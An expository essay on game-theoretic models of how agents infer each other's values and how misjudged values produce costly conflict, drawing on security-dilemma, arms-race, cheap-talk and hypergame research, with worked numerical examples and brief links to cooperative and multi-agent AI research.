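# How accurately agents model each other's values, and how misjudged values lead to conflict

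## The question and the terms it needs

Interacting agents, whether people, states or computer programs, choose their actions partly by what they believe the others want. A false belief about this can start a fight that neither side had any reason to start. Research on when this happens comes from game theory, the theory of how an observer infers goals from behaviour, simulations and laboratory experiments.

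Suppose two agents fish the same lake. Each wants the stock to last and normally leaves enough fish for it to recover. One year the first agent hears that a poor season is coming and catches extra fish as a reserve. The second agent, which has heard nothing about the season, sees the larger catch and concludes that its neighbour is greedy. It raises its own catch before the fish run out. The first agent sees this, knows of no good reason for it, and catches even more. The stock dwindles, though both agents always wanted it to last.

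*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern in simulated resource problems. Once one agent over-exploits a common stock, others often extract more in response, which speeds up the depletion. The paper does not claim that any agent misread another's motive. Retaliation may be sensible against a neighbour who really is greedy, but in the lake case it was a waste because the neighbour was not greedy.

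An agent's *values* are what it cares about and how much. Formal models represent them as a payoff, utility or reward function, three names for a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. A *value model* is one agent's representation of another agent's values. A *misattributed value* is one that an agent wrongly ascribes to another, such as the greed that the second agent in the lake case ascribed to its neighbour.

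The designer of such agents can give each one a value model of the others, usually the true one (a *supplied model*), or let each agent build its own from what the others do and say and from guesses about why (an *inferred model*). A supplied model would probably have saved the lake. But a designer can supply only what somebody knows, and outside a simulation often nobody knows the others' values. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons: people probably cannot fully state their preferences about broad matters, may lack conscious access to some of them, and have a motive to misstate the rest where interests conflict.

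In a simulation, the designer knows the agents' values because the designer wrote them. Giving agents a list of one another's values makes the simulation less realistic, because they never face the second fisher's problem. We therefore learn little from a peaceful run about how they would fare without the list. Agents can instead infer one another's values from behaviour. These inferences can be wrong, and more observation does not always correct them, because different values can produce the same actions.

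### Payoffs and best responses

Game theorists represent a situation like the lake with a *payoff matrix*. The rows are one player's options and the columns are the other's, and each cell gives both players' payoffs, the row player's first. The numbers below come from the stag hunt in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), with the hunting labels changed to fishing ones. In the original story, which goes back to Rousseau, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone.

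| Stag hunt | Other holds back | Other takes extra |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Take extra** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A *best response* is the option that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other does. Here the best response to holding back is to hold back, which gives 4 rather than 3, and the best response to taking extra is to take extra, which gives 3 rather than 0. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by switching alone. The stag hunt has two equilibria, one where both players hold back and get 4 each, and one where both take extra and get 3 each. Both players prefer the first, but holding back is risky because a player who does it alone gets nothing. A player who has no idea what the other will do, and so treats both options as equally likely, expects 2 on average from holding back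 and 3 from taking extra.

If each player's payoff for taking extra while the other holds back rises from 3 to 5, and the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Other holds back | Other takes extra |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Take extra** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

Taking extra is now the best response to everything. The only equilibrium pays 3 each, although both players would rather have 4 each.

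How much a correct value model helps depends on which game the agents are in. In an example from Dafoe and colleagues, it is all the agents lack. Two researchers, Row and Column, each choose between problem C and problem D. Column prefers C whatever Row chooses, and Row is content with either as long as they work together. If Row does not know Column's preference, Row may pick D out of fear that Column will, and both lose. If Row knows it, Row predicts that Column will choose C and does the same, and each gets the best outcome in the game. In the stag hunt, this knowledge is not enough. Two players who know each other's payoffs perfectly still face two equilibria, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that they also need some way to coordinate their intentions, such as talking. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model of the other's values makes no difference because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia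 of Philosophy notes, the argument for defecting requires only that each player know its own payoffs.

In a mixed case, Row has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and Column has those of the stag hunt. Row will take extra whatever Column does. If Column knows Row's payoffs and knows that Row is rational, it foresees this and takes extra too, so each gets 3. If Column instead held back because it mistakenly thought Row had peaceful values, it would get nothing. Knowing Row's values therefore protects Column from that loss, but does not make cooperation more likely.

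Nash equilibrium requires each player to predict the other's *behaviour* correctly, but not to understand the reasons for it. If two peaceful fishers each think the other is greedy, both will take extra. Each will then see the other take extra every season, as predicted, and will still be wrong about the other's values.

### Types, priors and updating

The matrices above assume that players know the payoffs. In the late 1960s, the economist John Harsanyi worked out how to analyse games in which they do not. Each player has a *type*, meaning its private characteristics, here mainly its values. A player knows its own type and assigns probabilities to the other players' types. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) reports that Harsanyi also argued that all uncertainty about a game's structure can be reduced to uncertainty about payoffs. This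 is one reason values matter so much in this theory.

In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, the economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) use types to combine the two matrices into a single game. A "normal" player has stag hunt preferences and would keep the peace with a peaceful partner. A "bad" player has prisoner's dilemma preferences and always makes the hostile move. Neither player can see the other's type. A player's *prior* is the probability it assigns to facing a bad type before it sees anything. *Bayesian updating* revises the prior after an observation by reweighting each hypothesis in proportion to how strongly it predicted that observation.

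The lake will do for an example, with made-up numbers. The second fisher starts with a 10 per cent prior that its neighbour is greedy. A greedy neighbour always takes extra. A moderate one, the second fisher thinks, takes extra in only 20 per cent of years. After seeing the large catch, it weighs 0.10 × 1 for greed against 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 for moderation, and the probability of greed comes out at 0.10 / 0.28, or about 36 per cent. Suppose a moderate neighbour would go back to restraint the next year. Before the large catch, holding back had an expected payoff of 0.90 × 4 = 3.6, better than the certain 3 from taking extra. Afterwards it has an expected payoff of about 2.6. One observation has turned a peaceful agent into one that overfishes, and it made no mistake in its arithmetic. (How much mistrust a peaceful player can bear before this happens depends on the payoffs.)

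The outcome depended on the second fisher's assumption that a moderate neighbour would take extra with a probability of 20 per cent. Had it also heard the forecast, it might have put that probability at 60 per cent for such a year. The same catch would then have raised the probability of greed only to about 16 per cent, holding back would still have been worth about 3.4, and the peace would have survived. The second fisher's observation was accurate in both versions, but an inferred model is only as good as the hypotheses about motive that go into it.

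### Costly conflict and opposed interests

Two agents have *opposed interests* where a gain for one means a loss for the other. *Costly conflict* is an outcome that leaves every party worse off than they would be under some agreement open to them. In chess, the players' interests are wholly opposed, so costly conflict cannot arise, because no other result would be better for both. The fishers have opposed interests in how to divide the catch but a shared interest in the survival of the stock, so they can quarrel over the division without ruining the stock.

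Most situations are more like the lake than like chess. Dafoe and colleagues arrange games on a range from pure common interest through mixed motives to pure conflict. They cite a classification of the simplest games, in which two players have two options each and only rank the four outcomes. The overwhelming majority of these 144 games contain some common interest. Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting from which someone could gain without anyone else losing. Their definition covers wars, lawsuits and exhausted fisheries. It is slightly wider than the one used here, which requires that *every* party could have done better.

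Agents can end up in harmful conflict even when none of them holds a false belief. A seller who is unsure how much a buyer values a good must weigh a higher price against the risk of refusal. The seller may estimate that risk soundly and still ask too much, so that the sale falls through even though a lower price would have benefited both. Hammond and colleagues, drawing on older results in economics and political science, trace such failures to private information, and they extend the point to avoidable fights between agents unsure of each other's capabilities and objectives.

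### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

Acemoglu and Wolitzky separate three ways in which imperfect information feeds conflict, and they illustrate them with Athens and Sparta before the Peloponnesian War.

*Mistrust* is uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities. Sparta might have been unsure whether the Athenian leaders wanted to dominate the Peloponnese, or unsure how strong the Athenian navy was. Only the first doubt concerns values, but in game theory both count as incomplete information about the opponent's type.

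*Misperception* is imperfect observation of an adversary's actions. For example, suppose a low-level Athenian commander acts more aggressively than Athens's leaders wanted, and Sparta takes this for Athenian policy. Sparta's mistake about the action then leads it to misjudge Athens's values, because it is inferring what Athens wants from something Athens did not choose to do.

*Misunderstanding* is uncertainty about what the adversary has seen, or about how much it now trusts you. For example, Athens enlarges its fleet, believes this preserves the status quo, and assumes Sparta sees it the same way, but Sparta sees a threat. Athens has a false *higher-order belief*, a belief about another agent's beliefs, because it is wrong about what Sparta thinks Athens wants. This error therefore also involves values, though indirectly.

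Older writing uses these terms differently. Robert Jervis's 1976 study, the classic on the subject in international relations, has "misperception" in its title but deals mostly with what Acemoglu and Wolitzky call mistrust. Mistrust is a probability distribution over the other player's possible types and may be fully justified, whereas misattributing a value is always an error. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's basic model, unfounded mistrust produces the same conflict as justified mistrust. The players behave identically whether one of them really is bad with a probability of 30 per cent or its opponent merely assigns that figure, provided that both know the figure and know that the other knows it.

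The second fisher saw the first fisher's catch accurately, so there was no misperception at the lake. It began with a little mistrust and ended by misattributing greed to the first fisher. The first fisher then had a misunderstanding, because it did not know how its catch had looked to the second fisher. The retaliation therefore seemed unprovoked.

A fourth kind of uncertainty, which game theorists call strategic uncertainty, is doubt about what the other players will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes it from doubt about payoffs, past moves or what others are thinking. In the stag hunt, two players may know each other's values and have seen every move correctly, yet each may still wonder whether the other will dare to hold back.

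### How the question reached AI research

For a long time, the best-known work on AI systems that face other agents had little need to model those agents' values. Its main examples were chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, where one side's win is the other's loss. A player in such a game already knows the opponent's values, because they are its own with the sign reversed. An equilibrium strategy also guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does, so a designer can build a very strong player without modelling any particular opponent.

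In their 2020 agenda, Dafoe and colleagues tried to measure this lean towards pure conflict, using keywords as a rough proxy for the kind of game a paper studied. They found that around 10 to 15 per cent of the citations of multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to studies of conflicting interests, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers and 4 per cent in other multi-agent papers. The agenda proposed a field, cooperative AI, to study games in which agents can gain jointly. They placed understanding, which includes knowledge of other agents' preferences, first among the abilities it would need, ahead of communication, commitment and institutions.

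By 2025 the emphasis had moved from abilities to dangers. In a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues listed seven risk factors for systems of many advanced AI agents. The first is information asymmetries, where some agents know things that others do not. They also warned that aligning each agent with its own user would not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge. They did not expect the problem of private information to fade as AI systems become more capable. An agent that can get a better bargain by hiding its values has an incentive to hide them, however capable it is.

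They did see one possible solution that people mostly lack. Software agents consist of code that another program can read, which might let them reveal private information in a form the other side can check, on condition that it won't be used against them. The agents would then give each other models of their values, and the designer would have to make false models hard to pass off.

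## Games in which peaceful players fear a hostile opponent

A peaceful agent that is unsure of another's values may arm or attack out of fear. Scholars of international relations call this the *security dilemma*, a term John Herz coined in 1950. The steps one state takes to feel safe make its neighbour feel less safe, and the two can end up in a conflict neither wanted. Game theorists have worked out how much fear is enough to cause such a conflict.

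### How much mistrust peace can bear

In the version that Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyse, two players, each either normal or bad (always hostile), choose a peaceful or a hostile move at the same time. A normal player has these payoffs:

| Own move | Other is peaceful | Other is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| **Peaceful** | 1 | −l |
| **Hostile** | g | 0 |

The *first-strike advantage* g is what a normal player gets by attacking a peaceful opponent. The *second-strike disadvantage* l is what it loses by staying peaceful when the opponent attacks. Since g is below 1 and l is above 0, a normal player always wants to match the opponent's move.

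Let p be the probability a normal player assigns to facing a bad opponent, and suppose it expects a normal opponent to keep the peace. The peaceful move then has an expected payoff of (1 − p) × 1 − p × l, and the hostile move has one of (1 − p) × g. The peaceful move is at least as good as long as

p ≤ 1 / (1 + l/(1 − g)).

With g = 0.5 and l = 1, the limit is one third. At a suspicion of 20 per cent, peace has an expected payoff of 0.6 and hostility 0.4. At 40 per cent, the payoffs are 0.2 and 0.3, so the normal player strikes. Raising g to 0.8 lowers the limit to one sixth, and raising l lowers it too. The same formula applies to the lake's stag hunt. Subtracting 3 from every payoff there changes nobody's choices and gives g = 0 and l = 3, so the limit is 25 per cent. The second fisher would therefore cooperate at a suspicion of 10 per cent but not at 36 per cent.

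Above the limit, conflict is the only equilibrium. Below it, peace and conflict are both equilibria, as in any stag hunt.

Peace also needs trust on both sides. Suppose everybody knows that Athens is normal, but Athens thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Sparta is bad. Athens will strike. If Sparta is normal, it will foresee this and strike too, so its correct model of Athens's values helps neither side.

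The theory takes the level of mistrust as given. To link the theory to history, Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite work by Besley and Reynal-Querol, who found that exposure to conflict in Africa between 1400 and 1700 predicts more conflict after colonial rule and lower trust today. This finding fits the model, but the study does not measure how likely any group thought its neighbours were to be hostile.

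### When a peaceful move looks hostile

If Athens moves first, Sparta can respond to what it sees. A hostile move always looks hostile, and a peaceful move has a 10 per cent chance of looking hostile. Sparta starts with a 10 per cent prior that Athens is bad. The probability of a hostile-looking move from a bad Athens is 0.10 × 1 = 0.10, and from a normal Athens it is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. After seeing such a move, Sparta raises its estimate that Athens is bad to 0.10 / 0.19, or about 53 per cent. This is well above one third, so a normal Sparta escalates even if Athens's move was peaceful.

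Athens knows this could happen and has to decide whether to risk the peaceful move. It will do so as long as its own suspicion of Sparta is no higher than

1 / (1 + l/(1 − π(1 + l))),

where π is the probability of a misreading. With the numbers above, this comes to 44 per cent, which is higher than the limit of one third when both move at once. By going first, Athens can show restraint and usually get restraint in return, whereas a hostile opening gets a hostile reply. Taking turns therefore favours peace in this example if misreadings happen less than 25 per cent of the time. With a suspicion of 10 per cent on each side, two normal players keep the peace nine times out of ten.

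More frequent misreadings can be safer. If a peaceful move looks hostile 25 per cent of the time, a hostile-looking move raises Sparta's suspicion to only 31 per cent, and Sparta does not retaliate. Acemoglu and Wolitzky credit the political scientist James Fearon with the point that signals of middling quality can do the most damage, because the responder trusts them enough to act on them even though they are wrong fairly often.

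We know little about how often such misreadings happen in practice. Acemoglu and Wolitzky speculate that they are more common between groups with little shared history, and in covert and cyber operations, where actions are hard to observe.

### Traps and cycles

Acemoglu and Wolitzky then have the players meet repeatedly, taking turns to move first. Their types never change, and each player cares only about its payoff in the current round. The long-run outcome depends on whether a player can tell that the other has misread it.

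Suppose each side knows how the other perceived its moves. If Sparta mistakes a peaceful move by Athens for a hostile one and turns hostile, Athens has no reason to think worse of Sparta's values, because a normal Sparta would do the same after such a misreading. So Athens keeps making peaceful moves when its turn comes. At some point Sparta sees one correctly, and since a bad player never makes a peaceful move, this observation proves that Athens is normal. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two normal players eventually settle into peace with probability one.

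If only the responder knows what it saw, the same error can last forever. Take a misreading rate of 5 per cent and keep the other numbers:

1. Athens makes a peaceful move, and Sparta misreads it. Sparta's suspicion jumps from 10 to 69 per cent, so it makes a hostile move when its own turn to go first comes.
2. Athens sees the hostile move. A normal Sparta could have produced this sight in two ways: Sparta misread Athens in the round before (5 per cent), or it did not and Athens is misreading Sparta now (4.75 per cent). Athens weighs 0.10 for a bad Sparta against 0.90 × 0.0975 = 0.088 for a normal one, and its suspicion rises to 53 per cent.
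3. A first mover in this case can bear a suspicion of 47 per cent, so Athens now makes a hostile move as well.
4. Sparta sees it and learns nothing, because a normal Athens and a bad one would both do this after seeing hostility. Nobody has a reason to try peace again.

The misreading alone would not have been enough. Athens also had to misunderstand why Sparta had turned hostile.

A higher error rate can prevent the trap, because a hostile-looking move is easier to excuse as a misreading when misreadings are common. If peaceful moves look hostile 10 per cent of the time, Athens's suspicion at the second step rises only to 37 per cent. This is below the 44 per cent it can tolerate, so the condition for a permanent trap fails.

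Acemoglu and Wolitzky consider private misreadings the more realistic case. A country is unlikely to know whether its neighbour blames a border skirmish on a hot-headed lieutenant or on a change of strategy.

In the last version of the model, each player remembers only how the other side behaved the last time it moved first. The players are like generations who know whether the groups are now in conflict but not how the conflict started. Conflict soon after a fresh start suggests that the other group is hostile. After many rounds, conflict is only weak evidence of this, because a mistake has had many chances to set it off. At some point a normal player concludes that it can infer little about the other group's values from the hostility, and it tries peace. The groups then stay at peace until one misreads the other again.

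With the payoffs and the prior used so far, this restart comes every 3 rounds if the misreading rate is 5 per cent and every 12 rounds if it is 1 per cent. Rarer misreadings start fewer conflicts, but each conflict lasts longer. Between two normal groups, the share of rounds with any hostility falls only from about 10 per cent to about 6 per cent, and stays near 6 per cent however rare misreadings become. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that mediators who only clear up misperceptions may achieve little. If both misperception and initial mistrust shrink towards zero, conflict disappears.

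They illustrate the cycles with Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought wars in 1851, in 1854 and at intervals until 1902, and again from the 1940s. Hard-line leaders negotiated the power-sharing deal of 1957, which suggests neither side's preferences had softened. But the fighting of the 1940s began partly because the Conservatives feared the Liberals would soon be able to shut them out of power permanently. Such a fear can be correct, so Colombia is at best a loose fit for a model in which misreadings start the wars.

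These results contradict an earlier argument by the political scientist Andrew Kydd. He used a one-shot model to argue that wars between two states that both want security are probably a small share of all wars, and a smaller share as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky agree for one-shot games, but find that better information does not remove these wars when players meet repeatedly and have short memories.

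### How a rare hostile type can make an arms race certain

In the examples so far, a 10 per cent chance of a bad opponent did no harm until somebody misread a move. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that a much smaller chance can do harm even when nobody misreads a move.

In their game, two states decide at the same time whether to buy new weapons. If neither does, both get 0. A state that arms pays a cost c, and gains m if the other is unarmed. A state that stays unarmed while the other arms loses d. Each state knows its own c but not the other's. The truly hostile states are those with c below m, which arm whatever the other does. The rest would arm only out of fear. Every state, even a hostile one, prefers neither state arming to both arming.

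Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, with m = 0.1 and d = 12, so that 1 per cent of states are hostile. A state that expects the other to arm with probability p will arm if its own cost is below (1 − p) × m + p × d. Because hostile states certainly arm, p is at least 1 per cent, so every state with a cost below 0.22 should arm. That makes p at least 2.2 per cent, so every state with a cost below 0.36 should arm, and the next step raises the share above 5 per cent. After 17 steps every state arms. These are steps of reasoning, which each state can complete before any state buys a weapon, so the arms race is certain even though 99 per cent of states would rather avoid it.

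Arming does not always spread this far. Baliga and Sjöström's *multiplier condition* requires that, for every cost c, d times the probability of meeting a state with a lower cost is at least c. If it holds, every state arms, however rare hostile states are. It fails when states with low costs are scarce enough. For instance, if the probability of a cost below x is (x/10)² and m = 1, hostile states again make up 1 per cent, but arming stops spreading at about 1.3 per cent of states. It stops sooner than in the previous example because fewer states are nearly hostile and so easily frightened into arming.

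The contagion also requires both states to be unsure of each other's costs. If both know one state's cost, peace becomes an equilibrium in most cases. In the example with evenly spread costs, peace is an equilibrium whenever the known cost exceeds 0.22, as it does for 98 per cent of states. An accurate model of one state's values can therefore prevent the arms race here, provided both states know it is accurate. Such a model could not help Athens and Sparta, because Athens's suspicion of Sparta was already above the limit.

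### What signals and talk can do

A state can try to break the chain by showing that it means no harm. Kydd's 1997 *spiral model* concerns signals of this kind that carry a risk, and *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) gives a formal version. Two states share a resource equally and can fight over it. Each first decides whether to mobilise, and the other sees its decision. Only a mobilised state can attack. Staying unmobilised proves peaceful intentions but leaves a state exposed if the other is hostile. If hostile states are rare enough, the states most reluctant to fight take this risk. Two less reluctant states may both mobilise even though they only want security, and each then attacks because it takes the other's mobilisation as a sign of possible hostility.

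In an example with made-up numbers, an attacker that strikes alone has an 80 per cent chance of winning. War costs each side 0.28 of the resource's value, and each state has a private cost of attacking, spread evenly between 0 and 0.29. About 7 per cent of states are hostile under these assumptions. If states could only choose between attacking and not attacking, all would attack. If they can also stay unmobilised, only about 13 per cent mobilise. Most of the remaining wars involve a hostile state, and only about one in forty is between two states that both wanted security. This fits Kydd's view that such wars are a small share of all wars, though the result depends on each state seeing correctly whether the other has mobilised.

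*Cheap talk* consists of messages that have no direct effect on payoffs and that nobody can verify. Every state wants the other to stay unarmed, whatever its own plans, and so has a reason to sound peaceful, which makes it unclear why such messages would help. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the simplest scheme fails in their arms race game. If states with low arming costs announced that they were hawks and those with high costs that they were doves, everyone would still arm.

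In the equilibrium that works, the toughest states and the ordinary ones both claim to be doves. Only a group in between, which Baliga and Sjöström call "fairly tough", admits to being hawkish. If both states say "dove", the ordinary ones stay unarmed and the very tough ones arm. If both say "hawk", neither arms. If the messages differ, both arm.

The fairly tough states gain from being candid because they care most about matching the other state's choice, and after saying "hawk" they know what the other will do. The very tough states would rather face an unarmed opponent, so they pretend to be doves. An ordinary state that hears "dove" may still face a very tough opponent, but it no longer has to fear a fairly tough one, which stops the fear from spreading.

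In the example with evenly spread costs, 1 per cent of states are hostile, and an arms race is certain if states do not communicate. Solving the equations for this example gives about 15 per cent very tough states, 5 per cent fairly tough ones and 80 per cent ordinary ones. Neither state arms in about 63 per cent of encounters, or about 85 per cent if only 0.1 per cent of states are hostile. The chance of an arms race approaches zero as hostile states become rarer still.

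A drawback of this peace is that very tough states sometimes arm against neighbours who trusted them. Baliga and Sjöström prove that no talk of this kind can prevent this entirely, and they give the 1935 naval agreement between Britain and Germany as an example. The British thought trusting Hitler was a risk worth taking, while he was signing treaties he did not intend to keep.

The same game also has equilibria in which everyone ignores the messages, and one in which talk prevents the arms race only about half the time. In their 2024 survey, Baliga and Sjöström say that talk cannot bring peace if all security-seekers would lose little by attacking. It also cannot solve a problem caused by a faulty warning system, because the doubt there is about what has happened, not what the other side wants.

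An enforceable treaty can do better in their war game. If a mediator proposes an equal division that binds both sides once both have signed, there is an equilibrium in which every type of player signs, because each expects war if it refuses.

### Beliefs about kindness

A player may mistrust another without suspecting malice, because it doubts that the other cares enough about it to cooperate. In *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (draft, September 2026), Hashidate studies this doubt in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player values its own payoff plus the other's payoff multiplied by an *altruism weight*, which only that player knows.

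Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 2 each, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. A player with an altruism weight of 0.6 then values the outcomes like this:

| Own move | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.8 | 0 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 |
| **Defect** | 4 + 0.6 × 0 = 4.0 | 2 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2 |

If this player expects the other to cooperate with a probability of 0.9, cooperating is worth 4.56 and defecting 3.92. If it expects cooperation with a probability of only 0.1, the figures are 2.64 and 3.28, and it defects. Hashidate expresses this as a cutoff, the lowest altruism weight at which a player with a given belief will cooperate. Write T for the payoff from defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. If q is the probability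 that the other cooperates, the cutoff is

((P − S) + qK) / ((T − P) − qK), where K = (T − R) − (P − S).

Here K is −1. The cutoff is 0.38 when q is 0.9 and 0.90 when q is 0.1, so a weight of 0.6 falls between the two cutoffs. Two players with that weight can cooperate or defect, depending only on what each expects of the other.

Whether this can happen depends on the sign of K. T − R is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and P − S is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector. If the loss is larger, expecting cooperation makes a player more willing to cooperate, so expectations of cooperation and of defection can both be self-fulfilling. If the gain is larger, expecting cooperation makes defecting more attractive, and there is only one symmetric equilibrium.

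The example above would have two equilibria even without private information about altruism, although Hashidate presents this as a case where private information creates them. If both players knew that both weights were 0.6, the table would already be a stag hunt, which has two equilibria. The draft's result for publicly known altruism also seems to be reversed when the loss exceeds the temptation, since it has selfish players cooperating and altruistic ones defecting. The cutoff formula does not depend on that result and holds up when checked against the payoffs.

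In the draft's example of two equilibria with private weights, the bad equilibrium is also fragile, because it requires everyone to be certain that nobody will cooperate. If players put even a small probability on cooperation, more of them want to cooperate than they expected, and their best responses move towards full cooperation.

Hashidate also considers players who doubt their own estimates of a partner's altruism. The less confident such a player is, the further it shifts its estimate towards the worst case. In one numerical example, a player's best estimate of the chance that its partner is sufficiently altruistic is 64 per cent, which favours cooperation. Moderate self-doubt lowers this to 36 per cent, and cooperation no longer looks worthwhile. These numbers are approximate because Hashidate's simplified calculation ignores how the partner would react. If Hashidate is right, then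 of two equally altruistic people with the same estimate of a partner, the more confident one should cooperate more often. The draft proposes a test of this prediction but does not run it.

### How much depends on the simplifications

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's players are either normal or bad. This leaves out the nearly hostile states through which fear spreads in the arms race game, so the model probably understates how dangerous a small doubt can be. It also makes peace too easy, because bad players never make a peaceful move, even to deceive. One correctly observed peaceful move therefore shows that a player is normal, and the proof that public misreadings always end in peace relies on this. The proof would fail if bad players could sign treaties to buy time, so a designer who lets agents judge one another by their conduct should not rely heavily on a single friendly act.

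Their players are also short-sighted, which probably makes the traps look worse than they are. A player that cares about the future has a reason to risk a peaceful move, because it may learn that the other side is normal and enjoy peace from then on. Kydd studied this in a two-round version of the security dilemma, which he called the reassurance game. Take g = 0.5 and l = 1 again, and let both rounds count equally. A normal player with suspicion p expects 2 − 3p over the two rounds if it opens peacefully. If it opens with a strike, it expects 0.5 × (1 − p), since the other player will take it for a bad type and strike back in the second round. Opening peacefully is therefore better when p is below 3/5, compared with 1/3 in a single round.

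Acemoglu and Wolitzky accept that far-sighted leaders might break a trap in this way. They mention Nelson Mandela, who wore the South African rugby team's jersey, until then a symbol of apartheid, at the 1995 World Cup. The gesture was also hard to misread, which would help even in their model. They do not include leadership in their formal analysis, so it is still an open question how patient a player must be to escape a permanent trap.

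The assumption that does most to hide errors is that both players know how much each mistrusts the other. Hashidate relaxes this assumption only partly. Players in that model may hold different and mistaken beliefs about altruism, but in equilibrium each still correctly works out the cutoff the other uses.

Without this shared knowledge, two players who trust each other can still fight. Suppose Athens and Sparta are both normal and each thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the other is bad. With g = 0.5 and l = 1, that suspicion is easily low enough for peace. But suppose each wrongly believes it is common knowledge that the other puts the chance at 40 per cent. Each then expects the other to strike out of fear, and so strikes first. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this problem in 1960 with a householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would like the burglar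 to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other expects to be shot.

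## Games in which a player is mistaken about the other's goals

Two states that trust each other can still fight if each is sure of something false about what the other believes. A player can also be sure of something false about what the other wants. This mistaken player considers only one possibility, which is wrong, and sees nothing to guard against. A mistrustful player instead weighs several possibilities and picks a move that makes sense given all of them. *Adaptation Procedure in Misinformation Games* (2024) describes players in Harsanyi's games of types as ones who "know that they do not know", and misinformed players as ones who "do not know that they do not know".

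A mistaken belief held with certainty is also harder to correct than uncertainty. Suppose the second fisher thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its neighbour is greedy, and then sees the neighbour hold back. A greedy neighbour never holds back, so the fisher learns that its suspicion was wrong. A fisher who was certain of greed would have given this observation a probability of zero, so Bayesian updating would require dividing zero by zero. The fisher would have to either give up its model of the neighbour or explain away what it saw, and Bayes' rule does not determine which.

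### Hypergames

In 1977 Peter Bennett proposed writing down a separate game for each player, as that player sees it, and called the collection a *hypergame*. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) formally defines each player's game by who that player thinks is playing, which moves it thinks each of them has, and how it thinks each of them ranks the outcomes. A player can be wrong about any of these, but only an error about the rankings means it has misjudged another player's values. Hypergame analysts usually work with rankings because real outcomes are hard to quantify.

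They sort hypergames by how much the players know about their disagreement:

- At level zero, everybody sees the true game.
- At level one, at least one player sees a wrong game, and nobody suspects it.
- At level two, at least one player knows that the versions differ, and can work out what the other will do in the game it thinks it is playing.
- At level three, a player also considers what the other believes about everybody's versions, including the player's own.

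Two players who both know that their versions of the game differ are still at level two, unless one of them also takes the other's awareness into account.

Suppose both fishers at the lake have the stag hunt payoffs, but the second is certain that the first is greedy and so takes extra. At level one, the first fisher suspects nothing. If it holds back, it gets 0 and the second gets 3. Both are surprised, since the first expected the second to hold back and the second expected the first to take extra.

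At level two, the first fisher has found out what its neighbour thinks of it. It foresees the neighbour's large catch and takes extra too, so each gets 3. Without knowing about the error, the first fisher would have got nothing. But the second fisher now sees what it expected of a greedy neighbour, and *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) notes that a player in such cases has no motive to revise its view. The first fisher could try to break the pattern by holding back for a year, but it would lose 3 and might not succeed.

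A player who knows about the other's error can also exploit it. *Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception (Technical Report)* (2021) uses a level-two hypergame to plan for a player whose opponent does not know all the moves that player can make. Trencsenyi and colleagues reviewed 49 studies from cybersecurity, robotics and several other fields, and deception is a frequent theme in them. Earlier work focused more on conflicts between states. *The arms race as a hypergame* (Bennett and Dando, 1982) models the arms race, the standard example of the security dilemma, using several accounts of how each side might see the other.

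### The Iranian hostage crisis

Iranian militants held Americans from the embassy in Tehran hostage from November 1979 to January 1981. The political scientist Steven Brams later modelled the crisis as two games, the one President Carter thought he was playing and the one Ayatollah Khomeini was playing. *Game theory analysis when playing the wrong game* (Zwillinger and San Clemente, 2023) reproduces his matrices, in which Carter can negotiate or intervene by force and Khomeini can negotiate or obstruct. The payoffs rank each player's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

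| Carter's move | Khomeini's move | Carter's payoff | Khomeini's payoff as Carter saw it | Khomeini's payoff according to Brams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate | Negotiate | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Negotiate | Obstruct | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Intervene | Negotiate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Intervene | Obstruct | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Carter's error is in the last row. He thought obstructing would be Khomeini's worst outcome if the United States intervened, but Brams ranks it as Khomeini's second best.

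If the two men had each chosen once, independently, this error would have made no difference. Negotiating is better for Carter whatever Khomeini does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 1). Khomeini's best response is to obstruct, which gives him 4 in both versions. The two games therefore have the same equilibrium, in which Carter gets 2.

The error matters once Carter can make threats. In Brams's theory of moves, players look ahead to how each would respond if the other changed course. Suppose Carter threatens to intervene unless Khomeini negotiates. In the game Carter has in mind, Khomeini gets 3 for negotiating and 1 for obstructing under attack, so he negotiates and Carter gets his best outcome. With the payoffs Brams gives Khomeini, he gets 2 for negotiating and 3 for obstructing under attack, so he obstructs. Carter can then back down, which gives him 2, or intervene, which gives him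 1. If he intervenes, the conflict leaves both men worse off than if he had backed down.

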